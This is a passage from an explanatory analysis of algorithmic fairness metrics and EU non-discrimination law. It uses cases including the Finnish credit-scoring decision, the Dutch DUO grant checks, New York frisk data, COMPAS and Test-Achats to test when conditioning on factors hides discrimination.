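| Age | It was not legitimate here, although it might be in assessing the creditworthiness of young people |

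In decision 216/2017 of 21 March 2018, the tribunal prohibited the company from repeating the practice. According to Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021), it found direct multiple discrimination (discrimination on several grounds at once) and set a €100,000 fine, payable if the company did not change its policy within six months. Svea Ekonomi told MTV Uutiset, a Finnish news outlet, that lenders used such scoring very widely and that its own decisions rested on an overall assessment of the individual. The second claim is hard to reconcile with its failure to ask about the credit applicant's finances. The company said it would appeal but never did, so the decision became final.

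One objection to the tribunal's reasoning is that every credit score applies other people's behaviour to the applicant. Even income predicts default only because earlier borrowers with low incomes defaulted more often. The tribunal's distinction makes more sense if it separates facts about a person's own finances from facts about the groups he belongs to. The tribunal did not ban statistics, and AlgorithmWatch notes that a lender without individual credit information may still calculate a score, as long as the decision does not rest on the score alone.

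The decision also goes further than EU law. Finland's *Non-discrimination Act* (Ministry of Justice, Finland, 2014) applies to most public and private activities, and its grounds include age, language and "other personal characteristics". In consumer credit, the EU directives cover only sex and racial or ethnic origin. A court applying only those directives could have reached the same result on sex and perhaps on language, but it would have had no basis for objecting to the use of age, or of rural residence unless residence was a proxy for a protected ground.

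In 2019 Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to change how it assessed creditworthiness. He found that the company could not use a categorical upper age limit, because age alone does not describe a person's solvency or willingness to pay (EDPB, *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, 2019). In 2026 the Finnish financial supervisor reported that some credit institutions had still not assessed whether the criteria in their scoring models complied with equality legislation (FIN-FSA, *Supervision release 8 April 2026*, 2026).

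### Equal errors instead of equal estimates

Sargeant and Magnusson think that the usual parity criteria measure the wrong thing. A difference between groups may be real, and they argue that the law often allows real differences but is less likely to allow a difference that exists only because the model is wrong. They therefore propose conditional estimation parity, which requires the average error to be the same for every group within a stratum.

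Let S be the model's risk estimate for a person and T that person's true risk. The estimation error is S − T. For every value l of the legitimate factors and every group a:

E(S − T | L = l, A = a) = E(S − T | L = l)

Sargeant and Magnusson's version of conditional statistical parity instead requires the groups in each stratum to have equal average estimates. The two criteria are the same if those groups have the same average true risk. Otherwise, a model cannot satisfy both. Suppose the true risk of a heart attack among the hospital's high-comorbidity patients averages 10% in group A and 14% in group B.

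| Model | Average estimate, A | Average estimate, B | Average error, A | Average error, B | Equal estimates? | Equal errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% | +2 points | −2 points | Yes | No |
| 2 | 10% | 14% | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 7% | 11% | −3 points | −3 points | No | Yes |

Model 1 satisfies conditional statistical parity by overestimating one group's risk and underestimating the other's, so the hospital might fail to treat some patients in group B who need treatment. Model 2 is clearly better for those patients. Model 3 also passes the new test even though it underestimates everyone's risk, because errors can be equal across groups without being small. Errors can also cancel out within a group. If a model overestimates risk by 5 points for half the patients in a group and underestimates it by 5 points for the rest, the group's average error is zero.

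Nobody can observe a person's true risk. A patient either has a heart attack or does not, and neither outcome shows whether the risk was 10% or 14%. Sargeant and Magnusson accept that the true model is unknown in practice and that estimation error is difficult to assess.

The problem is smaller for groups. The average true risk in a large group should be close to the share of its members who go on to have a heart attack, so an auditor can compare the model's average estimate with that share. If the model gives the 200 high-comorbidity patients in group B an average risk of 12% and 28 of them have heart attacks, the estimate is 2 percentage points below the observed rate of 14%. The margin of error is nearly 5 points either way, so even with 200 patients the auditor cannot conclude that the model is wrong.

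This comparison works only if the hospital records heart attacks equally well in both groups and follows up all the patients. It is harder to make for credit, because a lender never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid, and they may differ from those it accepted in ways that the model does not capture.

The Finnish case is a poor fit for the criterion Sargeant and Magnusson use it to illustrate. They conclude that the scoring system failed conditional estimation parity because it still ranked Finnish and Swedish speakers differently after conditioning. But that difference in estimates would be an error only if the two groups were equally likely to repay. The system based its points on how common poor credit records were in each group, so its average error for men or for Finnish speakers might have been close to zero. The tribunal would still have had the same objections.

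Their treatment of sex has a similar weakness. They define an illegitimate variable as one that would not appear in the true model of the outcome, such as hair length in a model of loan default. Since EU law prohibits the use of sex here, they write that the tribunal thought sex should not be part of the true model. But a legal prohibition can't change who defaults, so it is simpler to say that the law forbids some variables even though they predict well.

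Sargeant and Magnusson built their framework on UK law and formally limit it to the UK and related jurisdictions. They point out that British and EU discrimination law developed in parallel while the UK was a member state, and the test for justifying indirect discrimination is still much the same. But UK courts no longer have to follow new rulings from the Court of Justice, and no EU court has adopted their criterion. A hospital could use the criterion as evidence that a difference in estimates reflects real risk, but would still have to justify how it acted on that risk.

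### Looking for a less harmful model

The requirement that no less harmful means would achieve the same aim matters a great deal for models, because developers can often build several that are about equally accurate but select different people.

Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019), in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences*, found that removing gender from a European bank's scoring model for car loans did not change the model's accuracy, but did change the proportions of women and men whom the bank would accept. A lender could not tell from accuracy alone which version of the model did less harm.

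Suppose a developer adds blood-pressure readings to the hospital's original model. The revised model flags 310 patients in group A and 240 in group B, instead of 350 and 200, so the gap between the groups' flagging rates falls from 15 percentage points to 7. It flags the same total number of patients and identifies as many future heart-attack patients. The original model satisfies conditional parity, but the hospital would now struggle to show that using the original model is necessary.

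American lawyers call this a search for less discriminatory alternatives. In 2024, Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun published a method for lending models that either finds a less discriminatory linear model that performs at least as well or proves that none exists for the given data. Such a proof is useful to a lender, but it covers only the type of model and the variables that the lender tried. A better alternative might use information that nobody has collected yet. In the Finnish case, for example, Svea Ekonomi could have asked the man what he earned.

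In American employment cases, once the employer has shown a business need, the claimant normally has to identify a less discriminatory alternative. Under the EU directives, the defendant has to prove that its means are necessary, which is fairer when only the defendant has the data. Developers would be wise to record which models they rejected and why. Nobody can test every possible model, so a court would presumably ask for a reasonable search and an answer to any specific alternative the claimant raises.

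Cost makes it harder to compare a procedure with its alternatives. According to Equinet, Svea Ekonomi defended its procedure on economic grounds, and the Ombudsman replied that a quick and inexpensive method must still not discriminate. A lender can reasonably object to spending more on checking a loan than it will earn from it, but asking about income and debts would hardly cost that much. Sargeant and Magnusson add that a less discriminatory algorithm is only one alternative, and that the best option may be to use no algorithm.

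### The Dutch student-grant checks

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, could not justify the factors in its risk profile. Students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant than those who live at home, and DUO checks whether they have really moved out. Between 2012 and 2023, it used the profile to help choose which students to investigate, often by sending inspectors to their homes.

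The profile used three criteria: type of education, distance from the parents' address, and age. Ethnic origin was not one of them. The profile assigned a higher risk to students in vocational education than to university students, and a higher risk to students who were younger or lived closer to their parents. Staff then made a further selection by hand.

In June 2023, Dutch journalists reported on 376 students who had contested fraud accusations with a lawyer's help. About 97% had a migration background, but this figure covers only students who found a lawyer, and it does not show the rate at which DUO accused each group. Stronger evidence came in 2024, when the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit used figures from the national statistics office to confirm that DUO's process had selected students with a non-European migration background more often than students of Dutch origin.

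DUO's aim was legitimate, since the state may stop people from claiming grants dishonestly. The justification failed because DUO could not show that its criteria were a sound way to find those people. It had relied largely on assumptions and staff experience and had not properly evaluated the profile. The education minister apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024. That November, the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the selection had been discriminatory and unlawful because it lacked an objective justification. The same month, the government set aside about €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

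Distance from the parents' home shows why a plausible factor needs testing. A student who claims to live two streets from her parents may well be lying, since moving out brings her little benefit. But students whose families live in a city with plenty of colleges have no reason to move far, and many families with a migration background live in such cities. DUO needed to check a random sample too, and compare how often each group of students had broken the rules, because counting fraud only among the students its profile had selected could not settle the question.

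An auditor testing for conditional parity would have missed the problem if they had used the profile's three criteria as the legitimate factors, because any score passes the test when the auditor conditions on all the score's inputs. Any remaining difference between groups could only have come from the manual selection.

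## When does a conditioning factor hide discrimination?

When an auditor conditions on a factor, the result excludes the part of the gap between groups that comes from differences in that factor. This is useful if the factor justifies that part of the gap, but otherwise a discriminatory model can pass the audit, as DUO's profile would have.

To tell these cases apart, the auditor has to know why the factor differs between groups, and can seldom learn that from the data alone. Causal diagrams make the assumed reason explicit. In the table, an arrow means that one thing affects another, and a plain line means only that the two are associated. A is the protected characteristic, L the conditioning factor, D the decision, and U something the auditor has not measured.

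| Problem | Diagram | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | A — L → D | A lender uses a postcode that reveals a lot about ethnic origin and little about repayment |
| Result of earlier discrimination | A → L → D | A lender uses income, which is lower for some women because employers underpaid them |
| Common effect (collider) | A → L ← U → D | An auditor looks only at patients whom GPs referred, and the GPs' choices depended on both ethnic origin and severity of illness |
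| Unequal measurement | A → L ← U, and L → D | A hospital uses recorded illness, but doctors miss more illness in one ethnic group |

The best-known proxy is the high-school diploma in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), where the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required one for better jobs. Black employees were less likely to have a diploma, and the company could not show that having one made anyone better at the work. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues built a small model of the case in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*. Half the employees are black and half white, and both groups have the same experience, ranked from 0 to 1. The company promotes only people with diplomas, and their chance of promotion equals their experience rank.

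Suppose 70% of white employees and 30% of black employees have diplomas. The average rank is 0.5, so the company promotes 35% of white employees and 15% of black employees. Among people with the same experience, the gap still averages 20 percentage points, but it is zero among those who also have the same diploma status. More generally, if ρ is the correlation between being black and having a diploma (−0.4 here), conditioning on experience alone gives an average gap of ρ/2, and adding the diploma gives zero whatever ρ is.

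Income is a harder case because it helps predict repayment, and the lender did not cause women's low pay. An auditor who conditions on income can tell whether the lender treats men and women with equal incomes alike, but not how much of employers' pay discrimination the lender passes on.

Conditioning on a common effect misleads less obviously, because it creates a connection between the effect's causes that did not exist before. Suppose GPs see 1,000 patients from each of two ethnic groups, and half of each group is severely ill. The GPs refer 80% of severely ill patients in both groups, but 40% of mildly ill patients in group A and only 10% in group B. Severity is unrelated to ethnic origin among all the patients, but among those referred, 67% of group A and 89% of group B are severely ill.

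If the clinic then treats 70% of the referred patients in each group, it satisfies conditional parity with referral as the factor. But suppose the 70% in group A consists of 90% of severe cases and 30% of mild ones. At those rates, the clinic would treat 83% of group B's referred patients. It treats only 70%, so it must be treating some of them less often than equally ill patients in group A. Conversely, a clinic that used the same rates for everyone would wrongly appear to favour group B.

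Unequal measurement could affect the hospital's original model, which flags 60% of high-comorbidity patients and 10% of the rest. The hospital's records list 200 high-comorbidity patients in group B. Suppose doctors have overlooked another 100, whom the model therefore flags at the 10% rate. The model still passes the test on recorded comorbidity, but it flags only 130 of the 300 patients in group B who really have high comorbidity, or 43%, compared with 60% in group A.

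### Too few factors or too many

Leaving out a relevant conditioning factor also distorts the result, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias. An auditor of the heart clinic who ignored comorbidity would mistake the 15-point gap for unequal treatment of equally ill patients. The opposite error, included-variable bias, is adjusting for a factor that does not justify the decision, such as the diploma.

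It is difficult to avoid both by sorting variables into "in" and "out". Most variables predict the outcome at least slightly, and Jung and colleagues accept that even the diploma probably had some relation to job performance. Their solution, risk-adjusted regression, replaces the list of factors with a single number. It has three steps:

1. Use all the available information to estimate each person's risk of the outcome that the decision is meant to address.
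2. Compare decisions across groups among people with the same estimated risk, without adjusting for the other variables separately.
3. Work out how much the result could change if the risk estimates are wrong.

A diploma then counts only to the extent that it predicts performance. The second step is a test of conditional parity in which L contains nothing but estimated risk. In an early version, the team used this regression:

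log-odds of decision D = θ_a + g(estimated risk)

The function g describes how decisions depend on risk, and θ_a measures how much more or less often group a receives the decision at a given level of risk.

### Frisks in New York

The team applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. An officer who suspects that someone is armed may frisk them, which means patting down their outer clothing. Frisks suit the method because they have a clear purpose, which is to protect the officer, and because police record whether they found a weapon.

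To estimate risk, the team trained a model on the frisks among about a million stops from 2008 and 2009. They used it to estimate the chance that each person stopped in 2010 or 2011 had a weapon, including people officers did not frisk. The table gives the odds of being frisked relative to those of white pedestrians, so 1 would mean equal odds.

| Comparison | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
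|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| All recorded circumstances of the stop | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk only | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Adjusting for the full list of circumstances made the disparity look small. The list included entries such as "furtive movements", which were associated with race but did little to predict whether someone had a weapon. Adjusting for risk alone made the disparity larger than it was without any adjustment, because the white pedestrians whom officers stopped were more likely to be armed. Their estimated likelihood of having a weapon was 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for black and 1.7% for Hispanic pedestrians.

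This pattern suggests that officers stopped black and Hispanic people on weaker evidence. If so, a stop is a common effect of race and suspicion, much like the GP's referral. Even the "unadjusted" figures were conditional on being stopped.

The team also used the real data to build an artificial dataset in which the chance of a frisk did not depend on race once the other circumstances were known. Black and Hispanic pedestrians still had 1.6 and 1.7 times the odds of a frisk at equal risk, but a regression that controlled for all the circumstances showed almost no difference. As shown earlier, any model that ignores the group passes conditional parity if the auditor conditions on all its inputs. The same thing happened here with realistic data.

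Officers may have noticed things they did not write down. For the third step, the early version assumed a hidden factor that triples both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. The team judged this a demanding test after deleting 20 recorded circumstances from the artificial data and checking that the resulting range still contained the true disparity. In the real data, black and Hispanic pedestrians remained more likely to be frisked than white pedestrians at equal risk.

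The current version does not require a guess about what the hidden factor is like. Let R_i be person i's true risk and R̂_i the estimate. The analyst sets a limit ε on the average error:

(1/n) Σ |R_i − R̂_i| ≤ ε

An algorithm then approximates the largest and smallest disparities possible within this limit. The true risks must also match the share of frisked people in each group on whom officers found weapons. When Jung and colleagues divided the city's 76 police precincts into three sets by the racial composition of stops, the estimates were less secure than for the city as a whole. In the precincts with the highest share of non-white stops, an average error of 0.7 percentage points, which is large relative to the average risk of 1.7%, could have reversed the disparity or hidden one about ten times as large.

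A single disparity figure can also hide how the disparity changes with risk. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic pedestrians more often than equally low-risk black pedestrians, but the reverse was true at high risk. Which group was worse off overall depends on how the analyst weights the risk levels, as in the Kitagawa decomposition.

### When the recorded outcome is biased

The main weakness of risk-adjusted regression is that it depends on the recorded outcome. A weapon is either there or not, so the New York records are probably reliable for the people officers frisked. Many other records have label bias, a systematic gap between the recorded outcome and the outcome of interest that differs by group. One example is using healthcare costs to stand for medical need. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell mention two others in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*. Developers may train a model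 to predict arrest when they want to predict crime, or a high credit score when they want to predict repayment.

Suppose 14% of a certain kind of patient in group B will have a heart attack, but the hospital's records show heart attacks in only 10%, because some of these patients die at home without a diagnosis. The model therefore estimates their risk at 10%. Risk-adjusted regression then compares them with patients in group A whose true risk is 10%. If the clinic accepts both at the same rate, the adjusted disparity is zero, although group B's patients are at higher risk.

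The sensitivity analysis would not fix this. It assumes the recorded outcomes are right wherever the decision-maker took action, and includes only true risks consistent with those records. If the records are wrong, the correct answer may lie outside the range it gives. An auditor needs other evidence about the outcome, such as death certificates.

### Which pathways are permitted?

Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, ask the lawyer to choose between causal pathways instead of variables. They assume a diagram with two kinds of variables between the protected characteristic and the prediction. Mediators, such as education, may be affected by the characteristic. Confounders are associated with it but not caused by it. The overall gap then splits into three effects:

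- The direct effect is the change in predictions if a person's group changed but their mediators stayed the same.
- The indirect effect is the change that comes only through the mediators.
- The spurious effect is the difference that comes from the confounders.

A "business necessity" set lists the effects that the law permits. The name comes from the defence of business need in American employment law. An effect outside the set must be zero. An effect inside the set must be as large for the prediction as it is for the recorded outcome:

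effect of A on the prediction = effect of A on the recorded outcome

This second rule is better than simply declaring a factor legitimate, because a model that exaggerates the importance of a permitted factor would fail it. The same model can pass conditional parity, because everyone with the same value of the factor gets the same exaggerated estimate.

If the set contains no pathways, the model should come close to plain statistical parity. If it contains every pathway, the model should come close to predictive parity, which means that people with the same prediction have the same actual outcome rate in each group. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore see the two criteria as ends of a spectrum, although a model usually cannot satisfy both.

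They tested the idea on COMPAS, Northpointe's risk tool for criminal defendants, using data from Broward County, Florida. The mediators were juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the current charge, and the confounders were age and sex. They imagined a court that permitted only the spurious effect, and compared COMPAS with a predictor of their own from which they had removed the other two effects. The table shows differences in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, and positive numbers mean higher figures for non-white defendants.

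| Effect | Recorded reoffending | Northpointe's predictions | Corrected predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.08 ± 2.59 | 6.00 ± 2.96 | −0.72 ± 1.11 |
| Indirect | 5.06 ± 1.24 | 7.73 ± 1.53 | 0.25 ± 1.98 |
| Spurious | 3.17 ± 1.53 | 3.75 ± 1.58 | 2.75 ± 1.22 |

Northpointe's predictions failed the tests for direct and indirect effects, while the corrected predictions passed all three tests. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that Northpointe's tool violates the American legal doctrines, but this conclusion is premature. The tool does not take race as an input. Its questionnaire covers far more than the few variables in their diagram, and any influence the other answers have on the predictions is counted in the "direct" effect. A diagram with more variables might reclassify much of the 6 points as an indirect effect, which a court could permit.

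They also describe their choice of permitted effects as arbitrary. When they permitted more pathways, the predictions became more accurate and moved closer to predictive parity but further from statistical parity. Someone could defend each choice, so the calculation does not help a court choose among them.

The idea partly fits EU law. The Bilka test also requires a measure to meet a real need of the business, and the rule about the size of permitted effects resembles Enderby, where a shortage of pharmacists could justify only the part of the pay gap that it had caused. If a court permitted the indirect effect here, Northpointe would have to explain why the effect was 7.73 points in its predictions but only 5.06 in the recorded outcomes.

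The business necessity set either includes a pathway or excludes it, whereas EU justification also depends on whether a less harmful measure would work. A lender might show that income affects repayment exactly as strongly as its model assumes, and still fail to justify using income because savings would predict repayment equally well with a smaller gap between groups. Neither the business necessity set nor risk-adjusted regression tests for such alternatives.

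The three effects are also too broad for how EU courts examine factors. In Danfoss, the Court gave different answers for training, seniority and mobility, which would all belong to a single indirect effect. Plečko and Bareinboim say their method can test narrower pathways, but the number of pathways grows quickly with the number of variables. Another problem is that the spurious effect in their example runs through age and sex, which are themselves protected grounds in EU law, so a European lender could not treat them as harmless background variables.

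### Preserving or transforming inequality

In 2020, England cancelled its school-leaving exams because of the pandemic, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to predict pupils' grades. The algorithm relied on each school's past results, so strong pupils at schools with weak results received lower grades than they deserved. Black, Asian and minority ethnic pupils were more likely to attend such schools. An auditor who conditioned on the school's past results might have found little difference between ethnic groups, because the algorithm lowered the grades of strong pupils at the same schools whatever their ethnicity.

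Wachter and colleagues use this example to argue that an algorithm can reproduce the past accurately and still be unfair. They call a fairness metric "bias preserving" if a model that copies its training labels without error always satisfies it, and "bias transforming" otherwise. They classify 13 of 20 metrics from an earlier review as bias preserving, including equalised odds and predictive parity. Statistical parity and conditional statistical parity are both bias transforming.

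Suppose a company's past managers hired 40% of male applicants and 20% of equally qualified female applicants. A model that copied those decisions perfectly would satisfy equalised odds but fail conditional statistical parity when qualifications are the legitimate factor.

However, conditional parity can lose this advantage as the auditor adds factors. Let Y stand for the training label. A perfect copy passes conditional parity exactly when, for every stratum l and group a:

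P(Y = 1 | L = l, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | L = l)

A model that copies old decisions satisfies conditional statistical parity if the legitimate factors account for the whole difference between groups in those decisions. Imagine a bank that has always lent to people who have both a high income and a permanent contract, and refused everyone else. At each income level, women are less likely than men to have a permanent contract. If the auditor conditions only on income, a model that copies the bank's decisions fails, because it rejects a larger share of women than men among people with high incomes. If the auditor also conditions on contract type, the model passes, because everyone with the same income level and contract type gets the same decision.

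Classifying conditional parity as bias transforming is therefore correct by definition, but it offers little reassurance in practice. A perfect copy of the old decisions fails the test with no factors if those decisions differed between groups, but it always passes when there are enough factors to determine the decisions. Adding a factor can also make the test harder to pass. In the example of the bank with equal overall approval rates, conditioning on income revealed the disadvantage to women.

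Wachter and colleagues recognise that developers may choose conditions that make their models look good, so they want developers to publish their choices and summary statistics for others to challenge. They consider both types of metric suitable for diagnosing problems, but recommend bias-transforming metrics for decisions in areas with known inequality. This is because they read EU law as aiming at substantive equality, which means correcting real disadvantages as well as applying the same rules to everyone.

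Their legal argument is that a bias-preserving metric makes discrimination easier to prove, since a claimant would need to show only that the sector had a history of disparity. The developer would then struggle to show that the metric was necessary when a less harmful one existed. This seems to go too far, because the claimant in the cases discussed earlier had to show that a particular rule disadvantaged a group, and a sector's history does not establish what one model does. The court would also ask whether the model itself was necessary, not whether its developers had picked the right metric. A company that trained its model for equalised odds could still win if the model's decisions were justified.

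### When refusing to condition misleads

An auditor could avoid all these problems by using plain parity, but plain parity also gives the wrong answer when groups differ in risk or in real need, as the heart clinic's patients do. Wachter and colleagues warn that enforcing equal loan approval rates could mean lending to people who cannot repay because past discrimination has left them with lower salaries. More people in the disadvantaged group might then go bankrupt, worsening the inequality.

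Plain parity does not always favour the disadvantaged group either. In New York, adjusting for risk increased the measured disparity, so a police department that cited the unadjusted figures would have made its treatment of black pedestrians look better than it was.

An auditor needs evidence that does not depend on how the groups were treated in the past. For the heart clinic, the hospital could examine a random sample of patients from each group, regardless of what their records contained. If 20% of group B had high comorbidity, the recorded rate would be accurate, and the 15-point gap could reflect a real difference in need. If the figure were 30%, doctors would have missed a third of the cases, and the hospital could no longer rely on recorded comorbidity to explain the gap.

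## When may a model use sex, age or ethnic origin itself?

Even with accurate records of illness, a hospital must decide whether its model may use sex, age or ethnic origin to estimate risk. "Different risk estimates for different groups" can mean two things, which the law treats very differently.

In the hospital's original model, the groups' results differ only because high comorbidity is more common in group A, and conditional parity permits this. A different model could use ethnic origin as an input and give high-comorbidity patients an estimate of 44% in group A and 36% in group B. Conditional parity forbids this if comorbidity is the only legitimate factor, even if using ethnic origin makes the estimates more accurate.

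Conditional statistical parity does not reliably show whether a model uses a protected characteristic. Suppose a model gives high-comorbidity patients a 40% risk of a heart attack, but in group A, where half of these patients smoke, it adds 4 percentage points for smokers and deducts 4 for non-smokers. The average for high-comorbidity patients in group A is still 40%, so the model passes a test of average estimates, although a non-smoker in group A gets 36% and an equally ill non-smoker in group B gets 40%. Conversely, a model that has no data on ethnic origin can fail the test because it uses smoking and one group smokes more. A court hearing a claim of direct discrimination would ask how the hospital treated the individual, which a group average does not show.

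### The insurance exemption

The leading EU case on using a protected characteristic to estimate risk is *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011). It concerned Article 5 of Directive 2004/113, on equal treatment of women and men in goods and services. Under the "unisex rule" in Article 5(1), an insurer's use of sex must not lead to different premiums or benefits for individuals in contracts concluded after 21 December 2007.

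Article 5(2) let member states that did not already have a unisex rule exempt their insurers by allowing "proportionate differences" where sex was a determining factor in the risk, according to relevant and accurate actuarial and statistical data. These states had to publish the data, keep them up to date and review the exemption after five years, but the directive set no end date for it.

The parties relied mainly on statistics showing that women live longer than men on average and that men cause more serious traffic accidents. A man would therefore usually pay more than a woman of the same age for insurance that pays out on death, and less for an annuity, which pays an income for life. The exemption thus let insurers charge a man and a woman different prices even if they were alike in every other recorded respect.

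Belgium used the exemption only for life insurance. In June 2008 the consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals asked the Belgian Constitutional Court to annul the Belgian law, and that court asked the Court of Justice whether Article 5(2) was valid. All the governments and EU institutions that took part defended the article. The Commission's original proposal for the directive had rejected sex-based premiums as incompatible with equal treatment, and the Commission could not plausibly explain its change of mind, according to Advocate General Juliane Kokott's opinion, *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others* (2010).

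The Council of the EU argued that men and women were not in comparable situations, because insurers group people by statistical risk, which may differ between the sexes. The Court of Justice replied that comparability depends on the subject and purpose of the measure that draws the distinction. The directive's purpose in insurance was to introduce unisex premiums, and its preamble described Article 5(2) as permitting "exemptions" from that rule. The legislature had therefore accepted that men and women were in comparable situations.

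The Court accepted that the legislature could introduce equality gradually, with transitional periods or limited exceptions. But the exception in Article 5(2) could last indefinitely, which worked against the directive's objective and was incompatible with the Charter's articles on sex equality. On 1 March 2011 the Court declared Article 5(2) invalid with effect from 21 December 2012.

The Court did not examine whether the actuarial data were accurate, so the judgment leaves open whether good statistics can justify different treatment. Its reasoning is also somewhat circular, because the Council argued that the legislature had treated men and women as different for some kinds of insurance. The judgment is mainly about consistency. Kokott thought the Council could have left insurance out of the directive, but once it chose to legislate, its rules had to respect fundamental rights.

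Kokott went further than the Court. She accepted, more readily than the Finnish tribunal in the credit-scoring case, that insurers cannot predict each customer's future and may assess risk by group. But she objected to using sex to define the groups. Life expectancy also depends on work, diet, smoking, drinking and exercise, and she considered sex a convenient substitute for these factors, which are harder to record. Statistics can suggest indirect discrimination, but she found no case where the Court had accepted them as the sole justification for direct discrimination.

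Sex may still predict life expectancy after an insurer has recorded diet, smoking and everything else. If so, Kokott's argument about substitutes is weaker, and she has to rely on her other argument, that people cannot choose their sex and should not pay more because of it. Direct discrimination law often forbids distinctions even when they predict risk well.

### What insurers may still use

The European Commission explained how it thought insurers should apply the judgment in its *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011). The unisex rule covers agreements concluded on or after 21 December 2012, but not the automatic renewal of older policies. The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice.

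Insurers may still use factors correlated with sex, provided they are "true risk factors in their own right". In the Commission's example, a car insurer may charge more for a powerful engine, even if men drive more powerful cars, but it may not base the price on the driver's size or weight.

Weight could look useful to the insurer even if it had no effect on claims. Suppose 10% of men and 6% of women make a claim each year, and weight makes no difference within either sex. If men are 80% of heavier drivers and 30% of lighter ones, 9.2% of heavier drivers make a claim, compared with 7.2% of lighter drivers. An insurer using a model without data on sex would charge heavier drivers more, although weight predicts claims only because heavier drivers are more likely to be men.

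An auditor who accepted weight as a legitimate factor would find that the insurer satisfied conditional parity, because men and women of the same weight would pay the same. The Commission's test is better because it depends on whether the factor predicts claims for some reason other than its connection with sex. To check this, the insurer needs to know its customers' sex. Under the guidelines, it may collect and use this information for reserves, reinsurance and internal pricing, as long as individual premiums and benefits do not differ as a result.

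The Commission also allows health and life insurers to interpret some medical information differently for men and women. A woman with a family history of breast cancer will generally pay more than a woman without one, but the Commission sees no reason to charge a man more for the same history, because his risk remains very low. This practice fails conditional parity if family history is the legitimate factor, since men and women with the same history pay different amounts. The Commission reasons that the same medical fact indicates a different risk for each sex, much as the directive's preamble treats physical differences in healthcare.

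Directive 2006/54 lets some occupational pension schemes set different benefits for men and women when actuarial calculations justify the difference, and the Commission thought the judgment did not affect this provision. Whether a provider may use separate life expectancy figures for men and women can therefore depend on whether someone buys a pension privately or receives it through work.

### Age limits at work

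Age is the main exception to the strict rule on direct discrimination. Under Article 6(1) of Directive 2000/78, member states may allow different treatment based on age if it serves a legitimate aim, such as employment or training policy, by appropriate and necessary means. Article 4(1) contains a narrower exception that covers every ground in the directive. It applies when a job genuinely requires a characteristic related to the protected ground, such as physical fitness in the case of age.

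The Court of Justice has accepted some age limits for physically demanding or safety-critical jobs and rejected others.

| Age limit | Year of judgment | Accepted? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 for joining a German fire service | 2010 | Yes | Very few firefighters over 45 were fit enough to fight fires |
| 60 for Lufthansa pilots, under a collective agreement | 2011 | No | International rules allowed pilots to continue, with restrictions, until 65 |
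| 30 for joining a Spanish local police force | 2014 | No | Fitness tests would serve the purpose |
| 65 for pilots in commercial air transport, under EU law | 2017 | Yes | Physical abilities decline with age and accidents could be catastrophic |

In the fire service case, *Colin Wolf v Stadt Frankfurt am Main* (2010), Frankfurt had refused to consider an applicant because he was over 30. The Court decided the case under Article 4(1), so it did not need the special exception for age. According to Solicitors Journal, the Court accepted that breathing capacity, muscle strength and endurance decline with age. It also considered the time needed for training and the 15 to 20 years that a firefighter would usually spend on physically demanding duties.

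The city needed to predict recruits' fitness many years ahead. Some recruits aged 31 would no doubt still be fit at 50, but a test on the day they applied could not identify them. Older recruits would also spend fewer years fighting fires before moving to lighter work, which made it harder to staff the service.

The city of Oviedo tried to rely on the same judgment when it limited applications for 15 police posts to people aged 30 or under. In *Mario Vital Pérez v Ayuntamiento de Oviedo* (2014), the Court accepted that arresting offenders could require physical force, but found that the job did not require the "exceptionally high" fitness needed to fight fires. Oviedo already required applicants to pass demanding physical tests, some other Spanish regions had no maximum age, and nothing showed that the city needed to exclude people over 30. The limit also failed under Article 6(1), because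 officers retired at 65 and someone who joined well after 30 could still work for a reasonable period.

The two cases on pilots show that the safety argument must be consistent. In *Prigge*, the earlier case, the Court held that Lufthansa did not need to ban all pilots over 60 from flying. International rules allowed them to fly until 65 with a younger co-pilot (International Business Times, *EU Court Rules German Pilots Can Fly Until Age 65*).

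Werner Fries, a captain and instructor, challenged the age limit of 65 after Lufthansa stopped employing him as a pilot at the end of October 2013. He claimed his salary for the last two months of the year. The Court upheld the limit because it contributes to aviation safety, according to the Court's press release, *The age limit of 65 years laid down in EU law* (2017). Since the limit was in EU legislation, the Court tested it against the Charter instead of Directive 2000/78. Advocate General Michal Bobek had called the use of age alone, without a more individual assessment, a legitimate regulatory choice, according to agediscrimination.info's *Werner Fries v Lufthansa CityLine GmbH*. Fries still had a valid licence, so the Court accepted a generalisation that might have been wrong about him.

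An employer who wants to use age in a hiring model therefore needs a basis in national law, evidence that the job requires an ability that declines with age, and a reason why the employer cannot measure that ability directly. A correlation between age and performance is not enough. Few office jobs are likely to meet all three conditions.

Outside work, the directives do not restrict the use of age. According to the European Commission's 2011 guidelines, even the proposed horizontal directive would have let insurers keep using age and disability, because people of different ages, for example, are not in a comparable situation when they buy life insurance.

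### Blood donation and HIV

The Court was more cautious about group statistics in Léger (C-528/13), decided in April 2015. A French doctor had refused Geoffrey Léger's blood donation because Léger had had sex with a man, and French law permanently barred all men who had had sex with men from donating. The directives on employment and services did not cover sexual orientation in this situation, but the Charter applied because France was implementing EU rules on blood safety.

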